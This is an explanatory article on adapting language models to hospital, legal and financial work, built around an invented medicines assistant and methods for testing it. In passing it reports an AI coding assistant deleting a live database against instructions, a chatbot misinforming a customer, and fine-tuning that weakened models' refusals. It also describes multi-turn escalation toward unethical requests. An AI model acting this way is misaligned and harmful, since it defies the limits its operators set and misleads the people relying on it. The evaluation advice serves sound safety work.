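# Fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval: adapting language models to safety-sensitive domains

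## The three methods and what safety-sensitive work asks of them

Domain adaptation means making a general language model fit for one field, such as hospital pharmacy, contract law or credit assessment. A general model can write fluently about these fields, but it has usually not been trained on a particular hospital's prescribing rules or a particular bank's lending policy, so its answers may be plausible but wrong. Organisations mainly address this by writing instructions and examples into the model's input (prompting), searching a document collection for each question and adding the passages found to the input (retrieval), or training the model further (fine-tuning). The methods differ in cost, but in medicine, law and finance it matters more how often the resulting system is wrong, how quickly someone can correct it, and how the change affects desirable behaviour the model already had.

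### Weights and input

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how the text passes through several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every position, using earlier positions but never later ones. The program uses the state at the last position to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again.

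The input and the model's weights determine those probabilities. The input is the user's question and whatever the operator has put before it. The weights are billions of numbers that the layers use in their calculations. An input lasts for one conversation, while the weights stay the same for every user and question until somebody retrains the model.

Weights come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model a very large amount of text and gradually adjust the weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of training for one such model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining the version with 32 billion weights took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics processors, with most of that time spent on 5.5 trillion tokens. A model fresh from pretraining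 continues documents, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training, which took about nine days for this model, turned it into an assistant. The developers trained it on example dialogues, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by rewarding good answers. The result of both stages is the unadapted model, a general assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests but has not yet been adapted to any domain.

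Many researchers think post-training adds little knowledge and mostly changes how a model expresses what it learned in pretraining. Laubrock tested this idea by asking six models, before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers somewhat worse on average. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, however, post-training corrected answers that several of them had got wrong. A model that answers poorly may therefore still have the information.

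### Where each method acts

One line of notation keeps the methods apart. The chance that a model produces a particular answer is

p(answer | instructions, passages, question; weights)

where the bar means "given". Everything between the bar and the semicolon is input. The user supplies the question. Prompting changes the instructions, retrieval changes the passages, and fine-tuning changes the weights.

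Prompting covers any text an organisation writes once and includes in the input for every question, such as rules, worked examples or even whole documents. Much of it sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed how much prompting can do without changing the model's weights. On a trivia test, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0 percent with one worked example in the input, and 71.2 percent with several. GPT-3 accepted up to 2,048 tokens of input. Olmo 3, which is far from the largest model, accepts about 65,000, enough for a fair-sized rulebook.

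With retrieval, the added text depends on the question. A search runs first, and the passages it returns go into the input for that question only. The usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who connected a model of 400 million weights to a search over 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia. In simplified form, their system computes

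p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage; weights)

with the sum running over the passages found. The search supplies one factor and the model the other, so either can spoil the answer. On a set of real search-engine questions the system gave exactly the right answer 44.5 percent of the time. The best closed-book model in the comparison, which had to answer from its weights alone, managed 36.6 percent with 11 billion of them.

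Lewis and colleagues' system could still answer from its weights after retrieving passages. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, it was right 11.8 percent of the time. That is useful for trivia but worrying in a system that is supposed to answer only from a hospital's own rules, because the weights can also produce wrong answers.

Lewis and colleagues trained the search and the model together, but retrieval does not require this. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) classifies both retrieval and prompting as methods that leave the model's weights unchanged.

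Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which affect every answer, including answers to questions nobody had in mind during training. It also requires access to those weights. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. For other models, the organisation depends on a vendor's training service, and OpenAI has decided to close its own. An organisation can also change the instructions, retrieved passages and weights together.

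### What "fine-tuning" covers

Continued pretraining again trains the model to predict the next token, this time on raw text from the field, such as journal articles, guidelines and case notes. One project that Ren and colleagues survey used 3.5 million patient records. The aim is to put the field's vocabulary and facts into the model's weights. The drawback is that raw text contains no dialogues, and *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) starts from the known problem that naively applying this training to a finished assistant weakens its ability to follow instructions.

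Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with the desired answers, raising the probability of each answer token by token. A few thousand good examples from pharmacists would be ideal, but experts' time is expensive, and Ren and colleagues find that many medical projects have a stronger model write the examples instead.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns depends heavily on the grading. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a small model write eight answers to each medical question and a larger model check each answer against a list of points it should contain. A correct point earned 1, a missing point 0 and a wrong one −1. Yes-or-no grading would have given the same score for leaving out a drug interaction as for stating a false one.

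Papers do not use these labels consistently. *Advances in Large Language Models for Medicine* (Kan, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes "supervised fine-tuning" as essentially continued pretraining on medical text. A buyer who hears that a product "has had medical fine-tuning" should ask whether the model trained on raw documents, example answers or graded answers.

All of these procedures can update every weight or only a few. The common economical choice is low-rank adaptation, LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. The weights of a model come in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

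W' = W + (α/r)BA

Training changes only A and B. The rank r is the number of rows in A and columns in B, and the constant α scales the correction. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With LoRA at rank 16, A is 16 × 4096 and B is 4096 × 16, so training adjusts 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many.

B starts as all zeros, so the correction is also zero and training begins from exactly the unadapted model. Subtracting the correction later restores the original weights, which is useful when an adaptation goes wrong. Using thin matrices doesn't necessarily hurt performance much. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of example answers but fell behind once the data was more than the added matrices could hold.

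The size of a change to a model's weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found the weights and internal activity very similar. Yet when they removed the directions of change that fine-tuning had introduced, one medical model's average accuracy on medical tests dropped from 72 to 25 percent, while another's dropped only from 80 to 74 percent.

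### A hospital medicines assistant

The example here is an invented hospital, and all its figures are invented too. The hospital wants an assistant to answer staff questions about medicines from its own prescribing rules. These differ in places from the national reference books; for example, the hospital might cap a painkiller at a lower dose on general wards. A committee revises the rules every month. The users are pharmacists, who know the rules fairly well, and nurses, who may be asking in the middle of a night shift. When the rules do not cover a question, the assistant must say so and must not fill the gap with general medical knowledge, even if it sounds sensible.

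Three features make this use safety-sensitive. A wrong answer can injure someone. The user cannot easily check the answer, because that means finding and reading the rule, which is the work the assistant was meant to save. The hospital and its chief pharmacist must answer for the dose, and cannot justify it by saying that it came from the software. Legal and financial work can share these features, though the harm is lost money or a lost case instead of bodily injury. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites an airline chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, which led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, and a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation.

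In another of their examples, which is closer to the hospital case, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. No single component appears to have failed. The medicines assistant could make the same mistake each month, when its rules change.

### Reliability, controllability and prior behaviour

**Reliability** is how often the system is right, and how often it declines instead of giving a wrong answer. Declining for lack of information is called abstention, while declining because a request is harmful is called refusal. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system notices that it lacks support and abstains or passes the question to a person. Suppose the hospital tries two assistants that pharmacists can correct equally fast and that have kept the same general habits. Out of 100 questions, the first answers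 90 correctly and 10 wrongly. The second answers 85 correctly, abstains on 13 and gets 2 wrong. The first has higher raw accuracy, but under Zhu and colleagues' scoring, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, the second leads by 83 to 80. If a wrong dose is worse than a phone call to the pharmacy, the gap widens. An assistant that always abstained would never be wrong, so the hospital has to count both how often an assistant is right and how often it abstains instead of giving a wrong answer.

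Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to define reliability separately from accuracy, as consistent results on repeated runs, stable performance under small disturbances, confidence that matches the results, and limited harm from failures. Its measure of consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An assistant that is always right on 80 questions and always wrong on 20 scores a perfect 1. One that is right four times in five on every question has the same accuracy but scores 0.36. The hospital can avoid using the first assistant on the topics it gets wrong, but the second could fail on any question. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability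 had brought only small gains in reliability.

**Controllability** is how reliably and quickly the responsible people can make the system follow a rule, change that rule, and confirm the change. Two assistants can answer equally well and have equally good general habits but differ in controllability. Suppose a committee lowers a maximum dose. If the assistant retrieves the rules from documents, a pharmacist replaces a page, asks the question and checks that the new page appears in the input. If the assistant learned the old limit in training, somebody must retrain it and then try many wordings to find out whether it still gives the old limit. Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update their retrieval system's knowledge by replacing its document collection.

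Adding an instruction to a system prompt takes a minute, but the model may not follow it. Rabanser and colleagues describe how the AI assistant of Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Changes therefore need to be tested. Pan and colleagues call for retesting the affected parts after any change of prompt, model or tool, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold.

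**Preservation of prior behaviour** means keeping what the unadapted model already did acceptably, such as refusing harmful requests, admitting ignorance and following instructions. Other behaviour may need to change. The hospital, for example, wants the model to stop answering dose questions from general knowledge. Two fine-tuned assistants might be equally good on the prescribing rules, which both read from documents that pharmacists can replace. But when asked how to take opioids from the ward without leaving a trace, one might refuse, as the unadapted model did, while the other explains how. They would score the same on a test made up only of prescribing questions.

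Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Mistral, complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code, and treats this as a form of forgetting.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training improved the small model's health answers but made it worse at following instructions. Its score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health questions with grading criteria from physicians, rose from 6.3 to 39.0. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about things like format and length, fell from 87.3 to 74.7. A version trained without a procedure for separating answers with tied scores got only 44.4 on IFEval. Each version was trained only once, so the exact gap between them may be partly luck.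 Their averages over six medical tests were 51.8 and 51.5, so someone who checked only those averages would have missed the difference in instruction-following.

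## Stating the requirement and finding what the model lacks

Zhu and colleagues could measure how much worse their model had become at following instructions only because they had a score from before training. An organisation that writes its tests after training may have no earlier result to compare with. The hospital should therefore settle its requirements and build its tests before it changes anything. The tests will also help it find out what the unadapted model lacks, and so which method to try.

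### Ranking errors and setting limits

*Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), which compares language models with clinical pharmacists, begins by sorting prescription errors into fourteen categories. One covers wrong doses, intervals and durations, and another covers prescriptions that break formal rules. Language models introduce further errors, and *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen types, including invented studies, unjustified confidence and failure to ask for information the answer depends on.

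Each error then needs a severity rank. The World Health Organization's scale runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. Clinicians often disagree about an error's rank, so the hospital also needs a rule for disagreements. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used the more severe of two ratings. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed, which keeps one cautious rater from dominating a comparison between models. For a hospital setting its own limits, using the more severe rating seems better, since the one pharmacist who objects may be the only one who has seen that overdose happen.

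Wu and colleagues also show why the list must include omissions. In their study, physicians rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9 across 100 cases based on real consultations. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 counted as a severe error. Following the models' advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. The hospital's answer key therefore has to state both what would make an answer wrong and what an answer must contain, such as a warning to check kidney function first.

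Wrong answers and abstentions need separate limits, because a system can reduce one by increasing the other. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. The correct answer to each was yes, no, or not enough information. Two models had almost the same accuracy, 53.0 and 54.3 percent, but one approved 14.0 percent of the prohibited doses and the other 48.2 percent. When the researchers told a third model to check the dose, the timing and any missing information, it stopped approving prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9 percent, slightly below the score for always answering yes.

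Abstaining can do harm too. In 37 percent of Wu and colleagues' cases, doing nothing risked severe harm, a higher rate than for any model's advice. An abstention on a ward is less serious than that if the nurse can phone a pharmacist, but the risk rises if no pharmacist answers, as may happen at three in the morning.

The last part of the requirement is a list of prior behaviours that must survive. Besides refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance, the medicines assistant should still ask for a missing body weight and keep to a requested format. The team should write down even the obvious ones, since it is unlikely to test a behaviour that nobody listed. The hospital's requirement might then look like this, with invented limits:

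| What the hospital measures | Invented limit |
|---|---|
| Answers that could cause severe harm | None in 300 questions on high-risk medicines |
| Other wrong answers | At most 4 in 100 |
| Abstentions where a rule covers the question | At most 10 in 100 |
| Answers where no rule covers the question | At most 5 in 100 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | At most 2 percentage points below the unadapted model |
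| Instructions followed on format and length | At most 3 percentage points below the unadapted model |

### Building the tests

For the first four rows, the team needs a domain test made of questions about the prescribing rules. For the last two, it needs a regression test, which it runs on the unadapted model now and on every later version.

Real questions are the best starting point for the domain test, and a hospital pharmacy probably has a log of them. Pharmacists then add the rare and dangerous questions that a few months of calls won't contain. They should not assume the recorded replies are correct. Wu and colleagues started from real exchanges between primary care doctors and specialists, and rewrote details to protect the patients. When other specialists reviewed the rewritten exchanges, they changed the advice or added missing facts in 61 percent of cases.

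Experts agree much more on some kinds of questions than on others. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria from 262 physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases that more than one of them had graded. Kousar and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on only 8 of 230 dosing questions, probably because the answers followed from limits printed on the packet. The hospital's questions are more like the dosing questions, since a written rule settles most of them.

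Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect explained only about 3 percent of the variation, but question writers can address it by completing a vague question, or by leaving the question vague and recording that the right response is to ask for the missing fact.

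The test should contain several wordings of the same question. Wu and colleagues had physicians choose changes to each case that should not have affected the advice, such as adding an irrelevant past illness, and every model did worse on the altered cases. The test should also repeat each question several times. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which gave AI agents 100 tasks in health record systems, the best agents completed 46 percent of tasks but only 28 percent reliably over repeated attempts.

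Part of the domain test has to be held back until the end. Wu and colleagues deliberately put their published cases in one model's input and fine-tuned another model on them. Both became nearly perfect on those cases but not on the unpublished ones. A team that keeps adjusting its prompt until the model answers the known questions correctly can be misled in the same way. Suppose the hospital writes 800 questions. It could use 400 to find what the model lacks and keep the other 400 for the final comparison.

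Public benchmarks can help the hospital shortlist models and fill out the regression test. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), for example, pairs HealthBench with PatientSafetyBench, a set of 466 patient questions that invite dangerous advice, misinformation and similar faults. But public benchmarks cannot replace the hospital's own questions, because they contain none of its rules. Even adapting HealthBench for Japan, as *JHealthBench-L* (2026), required physicians to revise and review the grading criteria.

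### Diagnosing the failures

The team runs the unadapted model on the 400 diagnostic questions in three ways. The first run is closed-book. The second supplies the oracle passage, the rule known to contain the answer. The third supplies the passage and a few example answers written by pharmacists. Because each later run adds one thing to the run before it, a change from a wrong answer to a right one suggests what the model lacked.

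Often the model mainly lacks knowledge. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open-weight models 1,000 harmless factual questions. The models answered 4 to 10 percent correctly closed-book and 82 to 92 percent with the oracle passage. The second range is a ceiling for retrieval, since a real search also returns irrelevant text. When the models received distracting passages alongside the useful ones, accuracy was only 20 to 33 percent.

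When a model lacks knowledge, switching to a different one may not help much. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) tested five reasoning models on classifying enzymes. All of them did badly closed-book, and most had similar scores when given the information they needed. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, found that supplying the source page helped every model far more than letting it reason for longer. Gemma 4 31B scored below GPT-5.4 mini closed-book but above it when both had the page. A hospital that intends to use retrieval should therefore compare candidate models with the retrieved passages supplied.

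Some failures remain even when the model has the right text. In *ListQA*, smaller models struggled to combine facts from different parts of a table. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) gave models only the company documents each question required, and none answered every question correctly. Kousar and colleagues gave eight models a sheet of dosing facts. All eight became more accurate, but the best reached only 67.0 percent, and six became worse at noticing that a question lacked essential information. Giving a model a rule seems to make it more likely to apply the rule, even when it cannot know whether the rule applies.

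The medicines assistant must abstain when no rule applies, so the diagnosis has to cover that too. Suppose that 340 of the 400 questions have an answer in the rules and 60 do not. For those 60 no oracle passage exists, and the team supplies the nearest related rule instead. The invented results are:

| Result | Questions | What seems to be missing | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all three runs | 120 | Nothing | No change |
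| Wrong closed-book, right with the passage | 150 | Knowledge | Retrieval, or the rules in the prompt |
| Right content with the passage, but right form only with examples | 35 | Instructions | A clearer system prompt |
| Wrong with the passage, right with examples | 15 | A skill that examples can convey | Examples in the prompt, then fine-tuning |
| Wrong in all three runs | 20 | A skill, or a capable enough model | The same input to a stronger model |
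| No rule applies, and the model abstains | 33 | Nothing | No change |
| No rule applies, but the model answers | 27 | Instructions about abstaining | An explicit rule, with examples |

Of the 247 failures, 150 come from missing knowledge. Fine-tuning would be a poor remedy for these because the rules change every month. The 35 failures of form might be answers in milligrams per kilogram where the nurse needs millilitres, or correct answers that omit the rule's number. An instruction may fix them in an afternoon. These two groups and the 27 answers that should have been abstentions make up 212 of the 247 failures, and retrieval and better instructions are the first things to try for them.

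The 15 questions that needed examples are the best candidates for fine-tuning, though the hospital should first see whether the examples fit in the prompt. It should give the 20 questions that the model failed every time to a stronger model, with exactly the same input. If the stronger model gets 16 of them right, using it is probably easier than teaching the weaker one. The hospital would then have to run the regression test on the stronger model, because its default behaviour will differ, and check that it may send patient data to the vendor. If the stronger model also fails, the cause may be an ambiguous rule, a bad answer key or a calculation better left to ordinary software.

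The model also needs the passage for the 120 questions it always got right. It may have known the national dose, which happened to match the hospital's. When the committee changes the hospital's dose, the closed-book answer will be wrong.

The diagnosis gives a good first guess, but it doesn't prove the cause of any one error. *FinEval-KR* (2025) uses similar logic in finance. It supplies the facts that a model seemed to lack, and attributes the error to reasoning if the model repeats the same mistaken step. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, suggests that the two causes are harder to separate. An AI classifier first sorted wrong closed-book answers by cause, and two models then received the relevant knowledge for 702 of the questions. They corrected more of the errors attributed to missing knowledge than of those attributed to misapplying it, but they corrected most of both. Perhaps a clearly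 stated rule is also easier to apply. In practice, developers can test the diagnosis by trying the remedy and seeing whether the failures go away.

### What the numbers can support

After adapting the model, the hospital compares the results with its limits, and small numbers can mislead it. Suppose the assistant gives no severely harmful answer to 300 questions on high-risk medicines. If its true rate of such answers is p, the chance of getting through all 300 without one is

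(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. A clean result therefore still allows a true rate of about 1 in 100. The shortcut, called the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of trials. If staff asked 2,000 such questions a month, an invented figure, a rate of 1 percent would mean 20 severe errors a month. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 questions without a failure. These have to be separate questions that resemble real use, so ten wordings of one question do not count as ten.

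To find out whether the adaptation improved the answers, the team puts the 400 locked questions to the system before and after. Suppose that 12 answers are newly wrong and 30 are newly right. The other 358 got the same mark both times, so they cannot show which version is better. If the adaptation had made no real difference, the 42 changes should have split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

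χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42 ≈ 7.7

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the test gives all errors the same weight. A pharmacist still has to read the 12 newly wrong answers, because one of them could be a tenfold overdose.

The result also applies only to the model tested. Retraining the same model on the same data with a different random seed can change its behaviour. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports three runs of one recipe with different seeds, which produced models that failed to refuse 2, 15 and 69.5 percent of harmful requests.

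Prior behaviour calls for a different calculation. Here the hospital wants evidence that any loss is smaller than the limit it set, which statisticians call non-inferiority. Suppose it sends 1,000 harmful requests to both versions. The adapted model answers 20 that the unadapted model refused, and refuses 5 that the unadapted model answered. The loss is 15 in 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from using a limited sample, is

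√(20 + 5 − 15²/1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.005

or 0.5 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.5, from about 0.5 to 2.5 points. The hospital allows a loss of 2 points. Since the true loss could plausibly be larger than that, the adapted model has not met the requirement, even though the measured loss is below the limit. If the same proportions held in a larger test, it would take about 3,800 requests to bring the top of the interval down to 2.

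A common mistake is to accept a model because the test found no significant difference. Suppose the hospital had sent only 100 requests, with 3 newly answered and 1 newly refused. McNemar's statistic would be 1, far from significant, but the interval would run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 6. With so few requests, the test would miss most losses that matter.

### How scoring misleads

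All these calculations assume that someone has marked each answer correctly. With thousands of answers, most teams leave the marking to software.

The simplest way to count refusals is to search for set phrases. Paramkusham's scorer searched the first 600 characters of each answer for 24 of them, such as "I cannot", and an earlier version missed refusals typed with curly apostrophes. A phrase search can also count abstentions as refusals. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked harmful questions and supplied unrelated documents, models often apologised that the documents did not contain the information, but the same model might answer if given the right document. The hospital's scorer should therefore count refusals and abstentions separately.

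Another language model can judge the answers instead, but different judges can give different scores. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found only moderate agreement among three safety judges. In *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two models scored the safety of answers from 22 medical and general models. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.64 for single answers and 0.975 when averaged for each model. Averaging cancels many of the errors, so such judges can rank models well. But McNemar's test and the non-inferiority calculation depend on single answers, so an erratic judge will make them show changes that never happened.

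Judges do better with a narrow task. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared automatic scores with physicians' scores. A judge working through a list of specific criteria reached a correlation of 0.54, against 0.26 for a judge without one. Wu and colleagues asked their judge only to match a model's recommendations to actions that physicians had already rated. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

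κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge's kappa with physicians was 0.80, and the physicians' kappa with one another was 0.78. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, also compares its automatic judge against the agreement between physicians. The hospital can make the same comparison by having two pharmacists and the judge mark the same answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) provides 9,217 physician scores that can be used for a first trial of a judge.

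The shared sample needs to include many wrong answers. In *JHealthBench-L*, two reviewers agreed on 93.7 percent of the grading criteria, yet kappa was close to zero. They had approved almost everything, and two people who each approve about 97 percent of items at random will agree about 94 percent of the time. A judge that passed every answer could show equally high agreement on a sample with few errors.

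Even a perfectly consistent judge will miss errors that its criteria do not cover. Farrow and colleagues took answers to questions from HealthBench and two later benchmarks, inserted one clinically relevant error into each and scored both versions. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original beat the altered version 59.9 percent of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor built on clinicians' own conversations, did little better than chance, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's eleven. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the criteria caught least often, and in one example a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score. The clinicians agreed that such errors could change treatment.

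This makes "gives a safe dose" a bad criterion for the medicines assistant. The answer key should give the number, unit, interval and maximum from the rule, and any answer that contains a different dose should fail. Checking each claim against reference sources can catch some of the remaining errors. When Farrow and colleagues tried this on pairs with tied scores, the checker picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7 percent of cases and flagged 87.5 percent of those as unsupported. It also flagged claims in 55.3 percent of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes, but a pharmacist would have to check them all.

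Multiple-choice tests avoid most marking problems, but they leave out much of what happens in a conversation. The model is shown the possible answers, and nobody replies to its choice. Liu and colleagues tested their 22 models on 287 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam, and separately on conversations in which a user worked towards an unethical request over three turns. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 out of 10 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Some of that fall comes from the design, since a conversation could open with a harmless question, but an exam score could not have revealed it. Hospital staff will rarely attack their own assistant so methodically, but a tired nurse may well respond to an abstention by asking for just a rough dose, and both test sets should include that second message.

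## Adapting by prompt

In the invented hospital example, 35 failures were answers in the wrong form and 27 were answers where the model should have abstained. The hospital can try to fix both by rewriting the system prompt, which requires no training and which any pharmacist can read. The fix works only as well as the model follows the prompt, which varies with the model, the prompt's length and the users' behaviour.

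### How instructions and examples steer a model

Post-training makes a model likely to comply with instructions, so "give liquid doses in millilitres" makes an answer in millilitres more probable. Examples set a pattern. If a prompt contains three questions whose answers all end in a rule number, the model will probably end its answer to a fourth question with one too. Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model's weights do not change.

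Researchers have not settled how a model learns from examples in its prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four explanations. The model may recognise the examples as belonging to a task it met in pretraining. Its layers may carry out something like a small training run as they process the examples. Components called induction heads may find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copy what followed it. Or the model may condense the examples into an internal vector that stands for the task. More than one of these could be true. Whatever the mechanism, the model's answers depend on the order, labels and layout of the examples as well as their content, so the hospital should retest even after a change that looks cosmetic.

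### Writing the system prompt

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how to write instructions for a model that sorts content according to a written policy. It recommends separate sections for instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The medicines assistant has a different job, but it also has to apply written rules, and most of the advice carries over. Its system prompt might look like this, with invented wording and figures:

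| Part | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Role and limits | Answer staff questions about medicines using only the prescribing rules below. Do not diagnose. |
| Local rules | Rule 12.3: on general wards, adults may have at most 300 mg of tramadol in 24 hours. If a national reference differs, follow the rule. |
| Definitions | "General ward" excludes intensive care and theatre recovery. "Adult" means 16 or over. |
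| Worked examples | Six questions with answers written by pharmacists |
| Output form | Give the dose with its unit, the interval, the daily maximum and the rule number. |
| Abstaining and passing on | If no rule covers the question, say so and give the duty pharmacist's extension. If the answer depends on a missing weight, age or kidney result, ask for it. |

The second sentence of the local rules states which instruction takes precedence in a conflict, as the guide advises. The guide also warns against words like "generally" and "usually". A rule that says "usually at most 300 mg" leaves the model to decide which patients are exceptions.

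The guide suggests four to six short worked examples close to the boundary, on both sides of it. Most of the models that Kousar and colleagues tested became worse at detecting missing information once they had the dosing facts, so at least half of the hospital's examples should end in an abstention or a request for information. One could be a question about tramadol for a 14-year-old, whom rule 12.3 does not cover. Another could show a nurse responding to an abstention by asking for a rough dose, and the assistant repeating the pharmacist's phone extension.

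The guide recommends stating the output format near the top and again just before the examples. Requiring a rule number helps the nurse find the rule, and it lets ordinary software check that the rule exists and contains the dose given in the answer.

Broad principles are less dependable than specific rules. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten models written "constitutions" for medical ethics. The constitutions changed how the models handled patients' autonomy and fairness, but had almost no effect on beneficence (acting for the patient's good), where the models already scored highly. Adding "always put the patient first" to a hospital's prompt would therefore probably do little.

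### Putting the whole rulebook in the input

If the rulebook is short enough, the local rules section can hold all of it. The assistant then doesn't need to search for the relevant page, which a search could miss, and the hospital can update the assistant by replacing the text. But the hospital pays to process the whole rulebook with every question, and models become less reliable as the input grows.

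Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured the second problem with a synthetic reference book about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could have seen its contents in training. Five models were given increasingly long portions of the book. Up to a nominal 64,000 tokens, all five found single facts almost perfectly. At 128,000, Claude Haiku found 82 to 87 percent of the facts when they were presented as prose, tables or marked-up lists, but only 38 percent when they were in plain text. Other models did best with other layouts, and one did best with plain text in the longest portion.

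Questions that contained a false figure caused problems at much shorter text lengths. The models rarely agreed with the figure, but as the text grew longer they more often said they could not answer. Claude Haiku abstained on 14 percent of these questions at 16,000 tokens and 70 percent at 64,000, though it could still look up facts at that length. Gemini Flash abstained on fewer than 1 percent at 64,000. A nurse who asks "the maximum is 400, isn't it?" is asking this kind of question, so the hospital's tests should include some. In 5,760 attempts, the models never invented a fact that was missing from the text, but a model that abstained on every question would get the same result.

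If the prescribing rules came to, say, 40,000 tokens, putting them all in the input would be a reasonable first attempt. However, each of Eliav's questions needed only one fact. A prescribing question may need a dose rule, a kidney rule and an interaction warning, so performance could start to decline at a shorter input length. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) adds that long supplied passages can compete with instructions for a model's attention. If the hospital wants to include every ward protocol as well, it will probably need retrieval.

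### How many instructions a model can follow

In a second experiment, Eliav asked the same models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules covered features such as the word count, the closing sentence and words to include or avoid, and software checked them all. With 10 rules, 59 to 94 percent of essays followed every rule, depending on the model. With 40 rules the range was 9 to 31 percent, and with 80 it was 0 to 2 percent.

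Part of this decline is arithmetic. If a model follows each of n rules independently with probability q, it follows all of them with probability

qⁿ

and small failure rates add up. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed various instructions given singly. It avoided forbidden words 95 percent of the time, used bullet points as told 88 percent of the time and met a requirement on the number of sentences 73 percent of the time. By multiplication, it would manage all three about 61 percent of the time.

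Multiplication explains only part of the decline, because each rule also seems to become harder to follow as others are added. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed all 10 rules in 93.8 percent of essays. With 80 rules of the same difficulty, the expected rate would be 0.938⁸, or about 60 percent, but the actual rate was zero. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in reports by 24 model configurations, which followed 92 to 100 percent of individual instructions when they had 10, and 7 to 69 percent when they had 500. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop in compliance in nearly all models once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Some models favoured rules early in the list, and others favoured later ones.

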